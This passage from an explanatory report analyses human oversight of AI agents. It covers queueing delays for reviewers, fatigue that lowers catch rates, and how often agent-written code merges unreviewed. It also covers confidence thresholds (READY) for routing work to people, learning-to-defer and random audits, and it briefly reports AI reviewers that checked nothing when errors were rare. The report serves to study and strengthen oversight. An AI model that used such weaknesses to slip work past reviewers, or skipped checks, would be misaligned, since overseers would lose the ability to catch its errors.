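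If the limit is too sensitive, the agent may move back and forth between levels as its results vary by chance. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a waiting period before the agent can regain its authority. During that time people have to review its work again, perhaps at short notice. If the shop has moved the employees who used to approve small refunds to other work, a demotion will delay good refunds as well as stop bad ones.

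## Reviewer capacity: queues, delay and fatigue

If a demotion sends small refunds back to the shop's employees, each refund waits until someone is free to review it. The wait depends mostly on how much spare time the employees have. Employees who judge many requests in a row may also judge the later ones less carefully.

### Why delay rises sharply near full load

Suppose one employee reviews refunds and takes ten minutes on average, or six an hour. If five refunds arrive each hour, the employee is busy only 83 percent of the time, but the average refund waits 50 minutes before its review begins. If 5.7 arrive each hour, an increase of 14 percent, the average wait almost quadruples to about 190 minutes.

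These figures come from the simplest standard model of a queue, known as M/M/1. Let λ be the number of refunds that arrive per hour and μ the number the employee can review per hour:

average wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

For five arrivals this gives 5 / (6 × 1), or 0.83 hours. For 5.7 it gives 5.7 / (6 × 0.3), or 3.17 hours.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the employee is busy | Average wait | Refunds waiting, on average | Share that wait over an hour |
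|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes | 0.5 | 2% |
| 4 | 67% | 20 minutes | 1.3 | 9% |
| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes | 4.2 | 31% |
| 5.4 | 90% | 90 minutes | 8.1 | 49% |
| 5.7 | 95% | 190 minutes | 18 | 70% |

The delay grows because refunds arrive irregularly. The employee cannot use a quiet half hour to review refunds that have not arrived yet, and a busy half hour leaves a backlog. With five arrivals an hour, the employee has spare capacity to clear one extra refund an hour, so a backlog of six takes about six hours to clear. With 5.7 arrivals it takes about 20 hours, and another busy spell will probably come before then. With six or more arrivals an hour, the queue never stabilizes.

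The model assumes that refunds arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes a single reviewer who takes refunds in order, works at the same speed however long the queue is, and never takes a break. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the waits would halve, to 25 and 95 minutes. If an agent submitted its requests in bursts, the waits would be longer than the model predicts. The predicted waits are long-run averages. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, a queue that starts empty takes several weeks of working hours to reach its average length, so one busy day lengthens waits much less than a busy quarter does.

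Capacity estimates that ignore reviewers' breaks are wrong when agents work at night. If an agent proposes two refunds an hour around the clock, 32 are waiting after 16 hours without review. Two more arrive each hour, so an employee who can review six an hour needs the whole eight-hour day to clear them, even though the agent's hourly rate is only a third of the employee's.

The model also assumes that requests can wait forever, but many gates have a time limit. If the shop's gate failed open after an hour, many refunds would go through unreviewed when the employee was busy. If it failed closed, many customers would have to ask again. Expired requests would leave the queue and shorten it, so fewer would expire than the last column of the table suggests.

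Some agents, including some coding agents, stop after each request and wait for the user's answer. This keeps an agent's own requests from piling up, but the agent sits idle until the user responds.

### Growth in output and in review work

Anthropic reports that by August 2026, its interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). The report concludes that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

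That figure does not show that the employees were overloaded. An agent may be waiting because its user is checking another agent's work or has gone to lunch. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also points out that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost the business very little compared with a late security fix.

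There is better evidence that managing agents takes up a growing part of people's work. Anthropic calls this "meta-work", and its share of employees' interactive sessions rose from 10 to 22 percent, with 29 percent in infrastructure teams. The category covers reviewing plans and work for other agents, monitoring them, writing skills for them, and documenting working methods, so only part of the 22 percent is review. The figure is also rough, because an automatic classifier sorted a sample of 2,000 chats from one-line summaries, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report.

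Anthropic's engineers and researchers could not read everything their agents write even if they did nothing else. Hochstein lists the report's estimates of how many hours a person in each field would need to read a week of output from their own agents: 12 in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. At 40 hours a week, each engineer or researcher would need more than ten full-time readers. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is fast for code, but they also count intermediate work that nobody needs to check.

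Figures for code are larger but harder to interpret. In the third quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the company's securities filing, covered in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). Montoro notes that the company does not specify what counts as a contribution. For the second quarter, the technology news site The Decoder reported eight times the 2024 level, which Anthropic thought almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Unless the two figures count different things, output grew more than fivefold in one quarter.

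Commits per engineer, which rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level, are probably a better measure of the growth in review work. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic's employees deleted or reverted agent-written code about as often as code they had written themselves. That is reassuring about the quality of individual changes, although people may give agents the easier work. But if the fault rate per commit stays the same and commits rise fivefold, reviewers have about five times as many faults to find.

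*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. In 2025, across more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests. Their requests were 154 percent larger, review time was 91 percent higher and bug counts were 9 percent higher. Whole organisations did not deliver software measurably faster or more reliably. If "review time" means hours of work on each request, the heavy users did nearly four times as much review work in total. If it means elapsed time, some of the increase may be waiting. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from others in ways that affect these numbers.

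*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed people who review code, and most said they were seeing more pull requests than before. About 26 percent called low-effort AI-written pull requests from newcomers a major problem, and another 35 percent called them a minor issue.

### How much agent code people review, and how fast

A team that cannot keep up with reviews may merge code that nobody has read. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in a sample of public GitHub projects in mid-2025 were merged without review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14 percent, roughly the same as for human-written requests.

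The improvement looks smaller if the review has to be independent. For 40.1 percent of the agent-written requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written requests was 21.5 percent. Agents' code appears to get more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

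Agent-written requests also merged several times faster than human-written ones, with less discussion per changed line. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, measured decision times for agents' requests in popular projects, using data from 2025. The median was under an hour for Codex, nine hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. The averages were much longer, at about 19 hours for Codex and over 80 for the other two. Most requests got a quick answer, but some waited for days. The speed of a merge is not enough to tell whether the change was simple, the user merged their own agent's work, or nobody looked closely.

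*Habituation at the Gate* reports that reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented less as they gained experience. This can be consistent with the rise in coverage, because a larger share of requests may get a human review while each review becomes less thorough.

Many programmers believe that heavy workloads have this effect. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review and built a theory from the explanations they found. In the most common account, agents produce more code than reviewers have time for, so reviewers skim. Sustained pressure also makes reviewers less willing to do the job well, and polished code makes them less likely to suspect faults. The researchers present these as claims for others to test. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites 2015 work by Kononenko and colleagues that found an association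 between reviewers' workload and the quality of their reviews, though it covered only human-written changes.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse as they work, sending them more requests could let more dangerous actions through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, mostly hard cases, and labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning they should need approval or never run. An automated guard scores each action's risk, allows actions below a threshold and escalates the rest to a reviewer. A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it or if a tired reviewer approves it.

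The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, the capacity. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 percent:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls to 60 percent at the 45th review and 20 percent from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the guard's threshold to find what share of actions it should escalate to let the least danger through.

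| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating 64 percent of actions let through about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones, while escalating every action let through about 47. Full escalation did worse because roughly 60 of the 125 actions reached a reviewer who by then caught only one in five dangerous actions.

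Turan assumed this fatigue and did not measure it in people. A simulated reviewer who tires this badly will almost inevitably make full escalation look harmful, so the percentages are not forecasts for a real team. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study with human reviewers. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer never errs, which is optimistic, since Anthropic's testers missed most planted commands even early in a session and missed more later.

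Turan also argues that reviewers disagree about what is risky, but the three "reviewers" in that test were language-model personas: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Overall agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The test measures how a model behaves under three sets of instructions, so it is only weak evidence about how much people disagree.

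The order of the actions matters as much as their number. In Turan's model, a harmless request does damage only if it comes before a dangerous one. If the reviewer always saw the highest-scoring actions first, adding lower-scoring ones at the end could never let additional dangerous actions through. A live reviewer cannot sort actions the agent has not yet proposed, but can sort a backlog, given a reliable sign of which requests are serious. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who complains that agents present trivial requests with the same concern as urgent ones.

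A reviewer can run out of attention well before running out of time. At five refunds an hour, the shop's employee would pass Turan's capacity of 25 after five hours and, by the 40th refund at the end of the day, would catch only 70 percent of bad ones. A manager who tracked only the wait would miss this decline, and would think the problem was solved if the tired employee started reviewing faster. Spending five minutes on each refund instead of ten would cut the average wait at 5.7 arrivals an hour from 190 minutes to less than five.

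### Ways to raise capacity

Batching, or reviewing similar requests together, reduces the time reviewers spend switching between tasks. An employee who reviews six refunds from the same postal strike looks up the rules only once. If this cuts an hour's work to 45 minutes, capacity rises from six refunds an hour to eight. But if five refunds arrive each hour, the first in each batch waits about an hour for the sixth. The employee may also approve the whole batch after reading two or three, so the software should still require a decision on each refund. Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions but did not measure whether this changes how many faults people catch.

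Smaller changes are easier to review. Nachuma and Zibran found that projects merged larger agent-written changes less often, even after accounting for which agent wrote them and whether anyone reviewed them. Farrag cites a study by Destefanis and colleagues that found the same pattern for every agent it covered. Farrag also cites a study by Bosu and colleagues, which found that a smaller share of review comments were useful when a change touched more files. These are correlations, and large changes may involve harder problems.

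Splitting changes can also overload the reviewer. Suppose a ten-minute review takes two minutes to understand the context and eight to read the code. If the agent splits the change in half, each half takes two minutes for context and four for reading, so the two together take 12. If five of the original changes arrived each hour, splitting them would raise the reviewer's work from 50 minutes per hour to 60, and the queue would grow without limit. A reviewer may also miss a fault that appears only when the two halves run together. Even a small change requires context. Farrag found that at least 6.5 percent of reviewers' comments on agents' changes named existing code elsewhere in the project, and that such comments were more common in larger projects.

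Better evidence can make reviewers faster or more accurate, but experiments have not clearly shown that it does both at once. Compared with a short description, the approval screen built by Hossain and colleagues led people to refuse more unsafe requests but roughly doubled the time they took. The display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues helped people find errors faster but hardly changed their accuracy. A team that adopts a more demanding screen therefore needs to allow for longer reviews, or it will create a queue. Adding evidence also does not always help. In Nachuma and Zibran's data, agents that changed test files were no more likely to have their work merged, after accounting for other factors. Agarwal and colleagues' sources complain more about missing reasons, because a reviewer who does not know what the code is for has to work it out before judging it. A short statement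 of the change's purpose might save that time, provided a person has confirmed it.

AI-assisted review can point a person to likely faults or take over routine checks, but its effect on quality is disputed. Agarwal and colleagues quote one source that credits CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, with catching about 82 percent of planted bugs, and another that criticizes automated review for finding style problems but missing faults that appear only under heavy load. Farrag cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which AI tools' comments on human-written code led to changes less often than people's comments did. If many comments are useless, sorting through them takes up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

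The larger risk is that the person stops reading the code. Agarwal and colleagues' sources describe reviewers who check the purpose and design of a change and leave the individual lines to the tool. This division of work may be sensible, but eventually nobody may understand the code well enough to repair it. A team can test for over-reliance by planting faults that the tool is known to miss and counting how many the reviewers catch.

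Adding reviewers has the most predictable effect on delay. In the queue model, when 5.7 refunds arrive each hour, adding a second employee to share the work cuts the average wait from 190 minutes to about three. Having employees share one queue also reduces delay. When ten refunds arrive each hour, the average wait is 50 minutes if two employees each handle half of them separately, but about 23 minutes if both take the next refund from a common queue. A common queue works only if either employee can judge any refund.

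New reviewers take time to become as good as experienced ones. In research that Farrag cites, the share of a reviewer's comments that were useful rose over their first year, and parts of a program tended to have more defects after release when more people without expertise in them had reviewed them. Companies would also have to hire very quickly to match a fivefold rise in commits per engineer. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent. Hochstein warns that if the whole industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones, who are best able to review agents' work.

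## Deciding how much work people should review

A company that cannot hire reviewers fast enough has to decide which of an agent's candidates people will see and how many errors it can accept in the rest. In September 2026, the data company Scale AI published a method for making that decision, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). Chatrath and colleagues base their clinical audits on READY and measure the agent, the rule that sends work to people, and the reviewers together as one system.

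### The reliability of the whole system

Suppose an agent finishes a piece of work, and a rule then either accepts it or sends it to a person. Let c be the autonomous share, a the success rate of work accepted without review, and h the success rate of reviewed work (READY's own notation for h is a_h). The reliability of the system, R, is the share of all work that ends up correct:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

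In a hypothetical case, a hospital has 1,000 audits and accepts 700 of them without review, so c is 0.70. If 78 percent of those are correct, that gives 546 correct audits. Clinicians review the other 300 and get 90 percent right, which adds 270. The total is 816 correct audits, so R is 0.816. If the clinicians get only 60 percent right, they add 180, and R falls to 0.726. A hospital that requires 76 percent accuracy could use this agent with the better reviewers but not with the worse ones.

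The success rate of reviewed work, h, is different from the catch rate. A clinician who approves everything has a catch rate of zero, but h still equals the share of the reviewed audits that the agent got right.

### How a threshold sets the review rate

The agent in the clinical study gives each verdict a confidence percentage. The hospital picks a threshold, accepts every audit at or above it, and sends the rest to clinicians. Raising the threshold lowers c. It also usually raises a, because the audits that still pass have the highest confidence percentages.

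This works if the agent tends to give correct verdicts higher confidence than wrong ones, even if the figures are inaccurate. For example, an agent that gave 99 percent to every correct verdict and 95 percent to every wrong one would be badly overconfident, but a threshold of 97 percent would separate the two perfectly. If it gave 99 percent to every verdict, the hospital could not use the figures to choose which ones people should review.

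The average cost of a case is the cost of running the agent plus the cost of a review multiplied by the share of cases reviewed:

cost = agent cost + review cost × (1 − c)

Taken alone, this formula favours reviewing nothing. Chatrath and colleagues therefore set a reliability target first, then choose the threshold that meets it at the lowest review cost. If every review costs the same, this threshold sends the fewest cases to people.

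READY chooses the threshold on one set of cases and tests it on a separate set, to avoid relying on a threshold that did well by luck. The system qualifies only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target, so an estimate just above the target is not enough. A team that fails may not adjust the threshold and retest on the same cases.

### Sixteen agents, 750 clinical audits

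Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases with known answers, using half the cases to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. Across a range of targets, 95 percent of the thresholds that were chosen to exceed their target by five percentage points on the first half met it on the second, compared with 46 percent of those chosen without that margin.

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate but needed different amounts of review to qualify at a 76 percent target. The table's success rates for accepted work are calculated from the other published figures, and its hours assume ten minutes per review.

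| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Success rate of accepted work | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated system reliability | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Review time for 1,000 cases | 65 hours | 49 hours |

Reviewing every case would take 167 hours. Using Sonnet 5 saves 16 more hours than using GPT-5.4 because its confidence better separates correct audits from wrong ones. When a correct audit was compared with a wrong one, Sonnet 5's confidence was higher for the correct audit about 68 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for GPT-5.4 and the 50 percent expected from guessing.

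The researchers used the first half of the cases to pick this pair as an illustration, and another pair shows the opposite. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on that half, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, but Qwen needed 61.9 percent review and MiniMax 33.9 percent. Many of Qwen's cases shared the same confidence value, so a small change in the threshold moved a large group of them into review. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values and met its target only when every case was reviewed. A company should therefore compare agents at several targets.

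GLM-5.2 shows why the confidence bound matters. It needed review on only 10.9 percent of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2 percent, but the lower bound on that estimate was 72.5 percent, so it did not qualify. Even perfect reviewers could not have made it qualify, because they would have seen so few of the cases.

The results also depend on what counts as success. About 22 percent of the runs had a serious defect in the agent's procedure, including some runs with a correct verdict. Counting these runs as failures raised the average review rate across all systems and targets from 53 to 70 percent.

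### The assumption about reviewers

No clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewed work would be correct 90 percent of the time (h), and every result above depends on that figure. R is a weighted average of a and h, and a stayed below 90 percent at every threshold, so no amount of review could raise R above 90 percent. A hospital that needed 95 percent would need more accurate reviews or a more accurate agent.

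The researchers repeated the whole procedure with other assumptions, for 16 systems and 31 targets up to 85 percent.

| Assumed success rate of reviewed work | Average share sent to review | Highest target met without reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 53.0% | 85% or more |
| 95% | 44.6% | 85% or more |
| 100% | 38.9% | 85% or more |

At the 76 percent target, lowering the assumption about reviewers from 90 to 80 percent raises GPT-5.4's review rate from 39.2 to 68.8 percent, which increases review time from 65 to 115 hours per 1,000 cases. Sonnet 5's review time rises from 49 to 69 hours. Misjudging the reviewers can therefore add more review time than choosing the wrong agent.

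READY also reports a break-even value, the lowest h at which a chosen threshold still qualifies. Ignoring sampling error, the break-even value in the invented case is (0.76 − 0.546) / 0.30, or about 71 percent. In the study it was 67.7 percent for Sonnet 5 and 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4. A hospital can have specialists recheck a sample of reviewed cases to test whether its clinicians reach that level.

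The published results also show how many errors the clinicians would have to correct. Sonnet 5's threshold sent 111 of the 375 test cases to review, and the agent got about 61 of those right. If clinicians never overturned a correct verdict, they would have to correct 39 of the 50 errors (78 percent) to reach the assumed 90 percent accuracy, and about 14 (28 percent) to break even. For GPT-5.4, they would have to correct about 36 of 65 errors (56 percent) to break even.

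Correcting 78 percent of errors is more than any group managed in the earlier table of reviewer studies. If clinicians only matched the 39 percent rate of the programmers who looked for hidden defects, Sonnet 5's threshold would still qualify, but GPT-5.4's would not. Neither would qualify at the 13.6 percent rate of Anthropic's testers. Those groups did different work, and clinicians may do better on medical records, but clinicians also have to choose the right verdict from four after noticing that something is wrong.

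h is also likely to change with the review rate. A higher threshold sends clinicians more cases that the agent got right, which raises h, but it also leaves them less time for each. In Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two-thirds. A team should therefore measure h at the workload it plans to use.

### Better checks or more reviewers

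In the invented hospital with good reviewers, 184 of the 1,000 audits end up wrong, 154 of them among the 700 that nobody reviewed. Suppose the hospital can pay for 70 more reviews. If it picks 70 accepted audits at random, about 55 are already correct, and review raises that to 63, a gain of eight. If instead a new automated check flags 70 accepted audits, 50 of them wrong, review raises the number correct from 20 to 63, a gain of 43. The gain is about five times as large for the same clinician time because more of the flagged audits were wrong before review.

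With the worse reviewers, who get 60 percent right, the same check would add only 22 correct audits. If they do badly because they are rushed, and more staff would bring them to 90 percent, the hospital would gain 90 correct audits. Adding reviewers is also better when the remaining faults depend on something no check can detect, such as what a customer meant. Before deciding, a team needs to know how many of its errors are in accepted work and how many are in reviewed work.

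*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much review different tools need. The tests covered four models on six kinds of financial document work, with a limit of 1 percent on errors left after review. Reviewers had to check all the output of a plain tool that stated no confidence, since they had no basis for skipping anything. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49 percent, entirely because reviewers knew where to look. Its accuracy was slightly lower (94.8 percent instead of 96.2).

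Adding a self-check to the tool reduced review only to 44 percent and took 2.3 times as long as running the plain tool. The error limit held on new cases in 17 of 20 configurations without the self-check and 16 of 20 with it. Ahuja also calculated the minimum review needed by someone who already knew which outputs were wrong. For the plain tool this was 37.5 percent, so an estimate made with hindsight would have suggested that a reviewer could skip most of its output.

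A simple rule based on a known weakness can be as useful as a confidence score for deciding what people should review. Chatrath and colleagues sent every "indeterminate" verdict to review, whatever its confidence, and expected this to waste clinicians' time. The average review rate was slightly lower, at 48.9 percent compared with 53.0, because these verdicts were correct only about half the time. A team can find such weaknesses in its record of rejections.

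*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a threshold of this kind that Meta uses in production. A model scores each code change by how likely it is to cause trouble, and changes that score below the threshold can go live if they also pass fixed rules and a review by a language model. Meta relaxed the threshold from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often.

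The system selects low-risk changes, so those changes should cause fewer incidents even if its reviews add nothing. The most useful figure would be the incident rate among changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, the ones the new threshold let through. Adams and colleagues give only totals. Their results are good evidence that automated review can work at this scale, but they don't help much in deciding how far another company could relax its own threshold.

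### Learning to defer

READY's threshold stays fixed once a team has chosen it, and the method does not address which reviewer gets a case. Systems in research on "learning to defer" learn when to hand a case to a person, and sometimes to which person.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, then assigns the whole batch to minimise the cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload. An analyst who is the best at everything still gets only the cases where that advantage matters most. In tests on fraud alerts, this reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent, but all nine analysts were simulated.

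Two newer methods address what the previous method leaves fixed. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes how to learn who is good at which task while the work is under way. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a reviewer's expected accuracy change with the amount of work they have already done.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the queue. Their rule sends a case to an expert if

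chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review + cost of the extra delay

Suppose a shop's refund has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, an error costs $60 and a review costs $5. The expected loss is $6, so the shop should review the refund if nobody is waiting. If the queue is long and one more case adds $2 of delay for other customers, the review costs $7 in total and the shop should accept the refund without it. The expected loss needed to justify a review therefore rises as the queue grows.

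The rule assumes that reviewers are always right. If they catch only 60 percent of bad refunds, a review prevents an expected loss of $3.60, which is less than the review costs even when nobody is waiting. When reviewers miss more errors, fewer cases are worth reviewing, and the money may be better spent on improving the reviews.

A system that learns from its reviewers can also stop asking for review too early, because it gets feedback only on the cases people review. If the first few refunds for damaged goods happen to be correct, the system may classify such refunds as safe, stop sending them to people, and never get the feedback that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the agent's accuracy at each level of confidence, so the system keeps sending cases to experts until it has enough evidence to stop.

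Tests of the method used small language models and included medical exam questions. Each model answered a question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79 percent of the time and the smaller one 68 percent. A rule that treated this confidence as the chance of being right fell short of the best possible policy by 20 to 65 times as much as the best version of the learning method did.

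A rule that weighs checking time against time lost to errors can also justify checking nothing. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers received drafts containing figures from company accounts. Looking up a figure took three minutes and an escaped error wasted ten hours, so a full check saved time on average once the error rate passed 4.5 percent. When the reviewers knew the rate was 2 percent, three in four checked nothing. Skipping the checks at that rate saves time on average, provided that no single error wastes far more than ten hours.

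### Rare and severe faults

Reliability counts every failure equally. Suppose two refund systems each make 40 mistakes in 1,000 refunds. Every mistake in the first system costs $20, while the second makes 39 mistakes that cost $20 each and one that costs $50,000. Both systems are 96 percent reliable, but the first loses $800 and the second loses $50,780.

READY therefore allows a separate limit on losses. The limit can cap the probability of a specific event, such as paying more than $10,000 to the wrong person, or the average loss among the worst cases (conditional value at risk). For the worst 1 percent of refunds (ten per system), the average loss is $20 in the first system and $5,018 in the second, so only the first would meet a $100 limit.

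Such a limit is hard to verify from a small test. The worst 1 percent of 375 cases is about four cases, and a disaster that happens once in 10,000 cases will probably not appear in the test. Chatrath and colleagues say that a team with too few cases should report insufficient evidence rather than relax the limit. They did not apply a loss limit in the clinical study.

It is safer to leave severe actions out of the calculation and always require approval for them, so that a long queue can't lower their chance of review. Meta does something similar by excluding code covered by financial-reporting law. It also requires that a set of instructions for its code-writing agent cause no production incidents for 60 days before the agent's changes can go live without review.

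### Auditing the work nobody reviewed

The researchers in the clinical study had an answer key. A hospital using the agent has none, so it does not know a, and errors in accepted work stay hidden unless somebody looks for them. The most reliable way to estimate how many there are is to audit a random sample of the accepted work.

Suppose the invented hospital draws 100 of its 700 accepted audits at random, and specialists find 22 wrong. That suggests 154 errors among the 700, with a plausible range of about 100 to 220. Reviewers also miss some errors. If specialists check 50 of the 300 reviewed audits and find five wrong, that adds about 30, for an estimated total of 184 escaped errors. The second sample also measures h, which the study had to assume.

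The sample has to be random because complaints and low confidence scores lead auditors to unusual cases. Auditors should work without seeing earlier verdicts. *PaperAnchor* (2026), a study of numbers that AI agents wrote into research reports, drew 300 of 1,192 numbers before anyone looked at a checker's verdict. Two models audited them from the raw data. Both found the same 13 errors, about 4 percent of the sample, and they disagreed about nine more. An earlier audit, in which the model could read the recipes attached to the numbers, had reported 40 errors. A later blind audit disagreed with 17 of them.

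A team may want to audit some work more heavily than the rest. Suppose the hospital audits half of its 100 most serious accepted cases and a tenth of the other 600. It finds 5 errors in the first group and 12 in the second. Each error in the first group represents two errors and each in the second represents ten, so the hospital estimates 130 errors across all 700 cases. This method works only if every case had a known chance of selection above zero.

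In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) combine random human audits with an automated judge. The judge's verdicts on all the work give a first estimate of the success rate, and the audited cases correct it. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, and a good judge makes it more precise. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting the judge with error rates measured once on other work gave success rates that were off by up to 24.5 percentage points, while random audits kept the average error below 0.3 points. Concentrating audits on uncertain cases was only slightly more precise than giving every case the same chance of being audited, so most teams can use the simpler method.

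Even a small audit can reveal a common problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes asking researchers to explain work that AI did for them. If a quarter of the work would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of including at least one failure. Checking for a rare fault takes a far larger audit, just as it takes a longer run of clean approvals.

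An auditor also learns less from similar cases, such as refunds that follow one postal strike, than from the same number of unrelated ones. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied a model that judges whether agents completed their tasks. One collection had 32 tasks with eight attempts at each, and attempts at the same task tended to succeed or fail together. A standard calculation that treated all attempts as independent let the model decide 98 percent of them, and was supposed to limit the chance of an error rate above 20 percent to 5 percent. When the researchers redrew whole tasks at random, the error rate exceeded 20 percent in 17.5 percent of the draws.

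Repeated checking can let an agent qualify for promotion by luck, and it also distorts audits. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits with a check after every case. Ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5 percent of the audits. Intervals designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5 percent, but they were wider, so a team that wants to check results early has to accept a less precise estimate.
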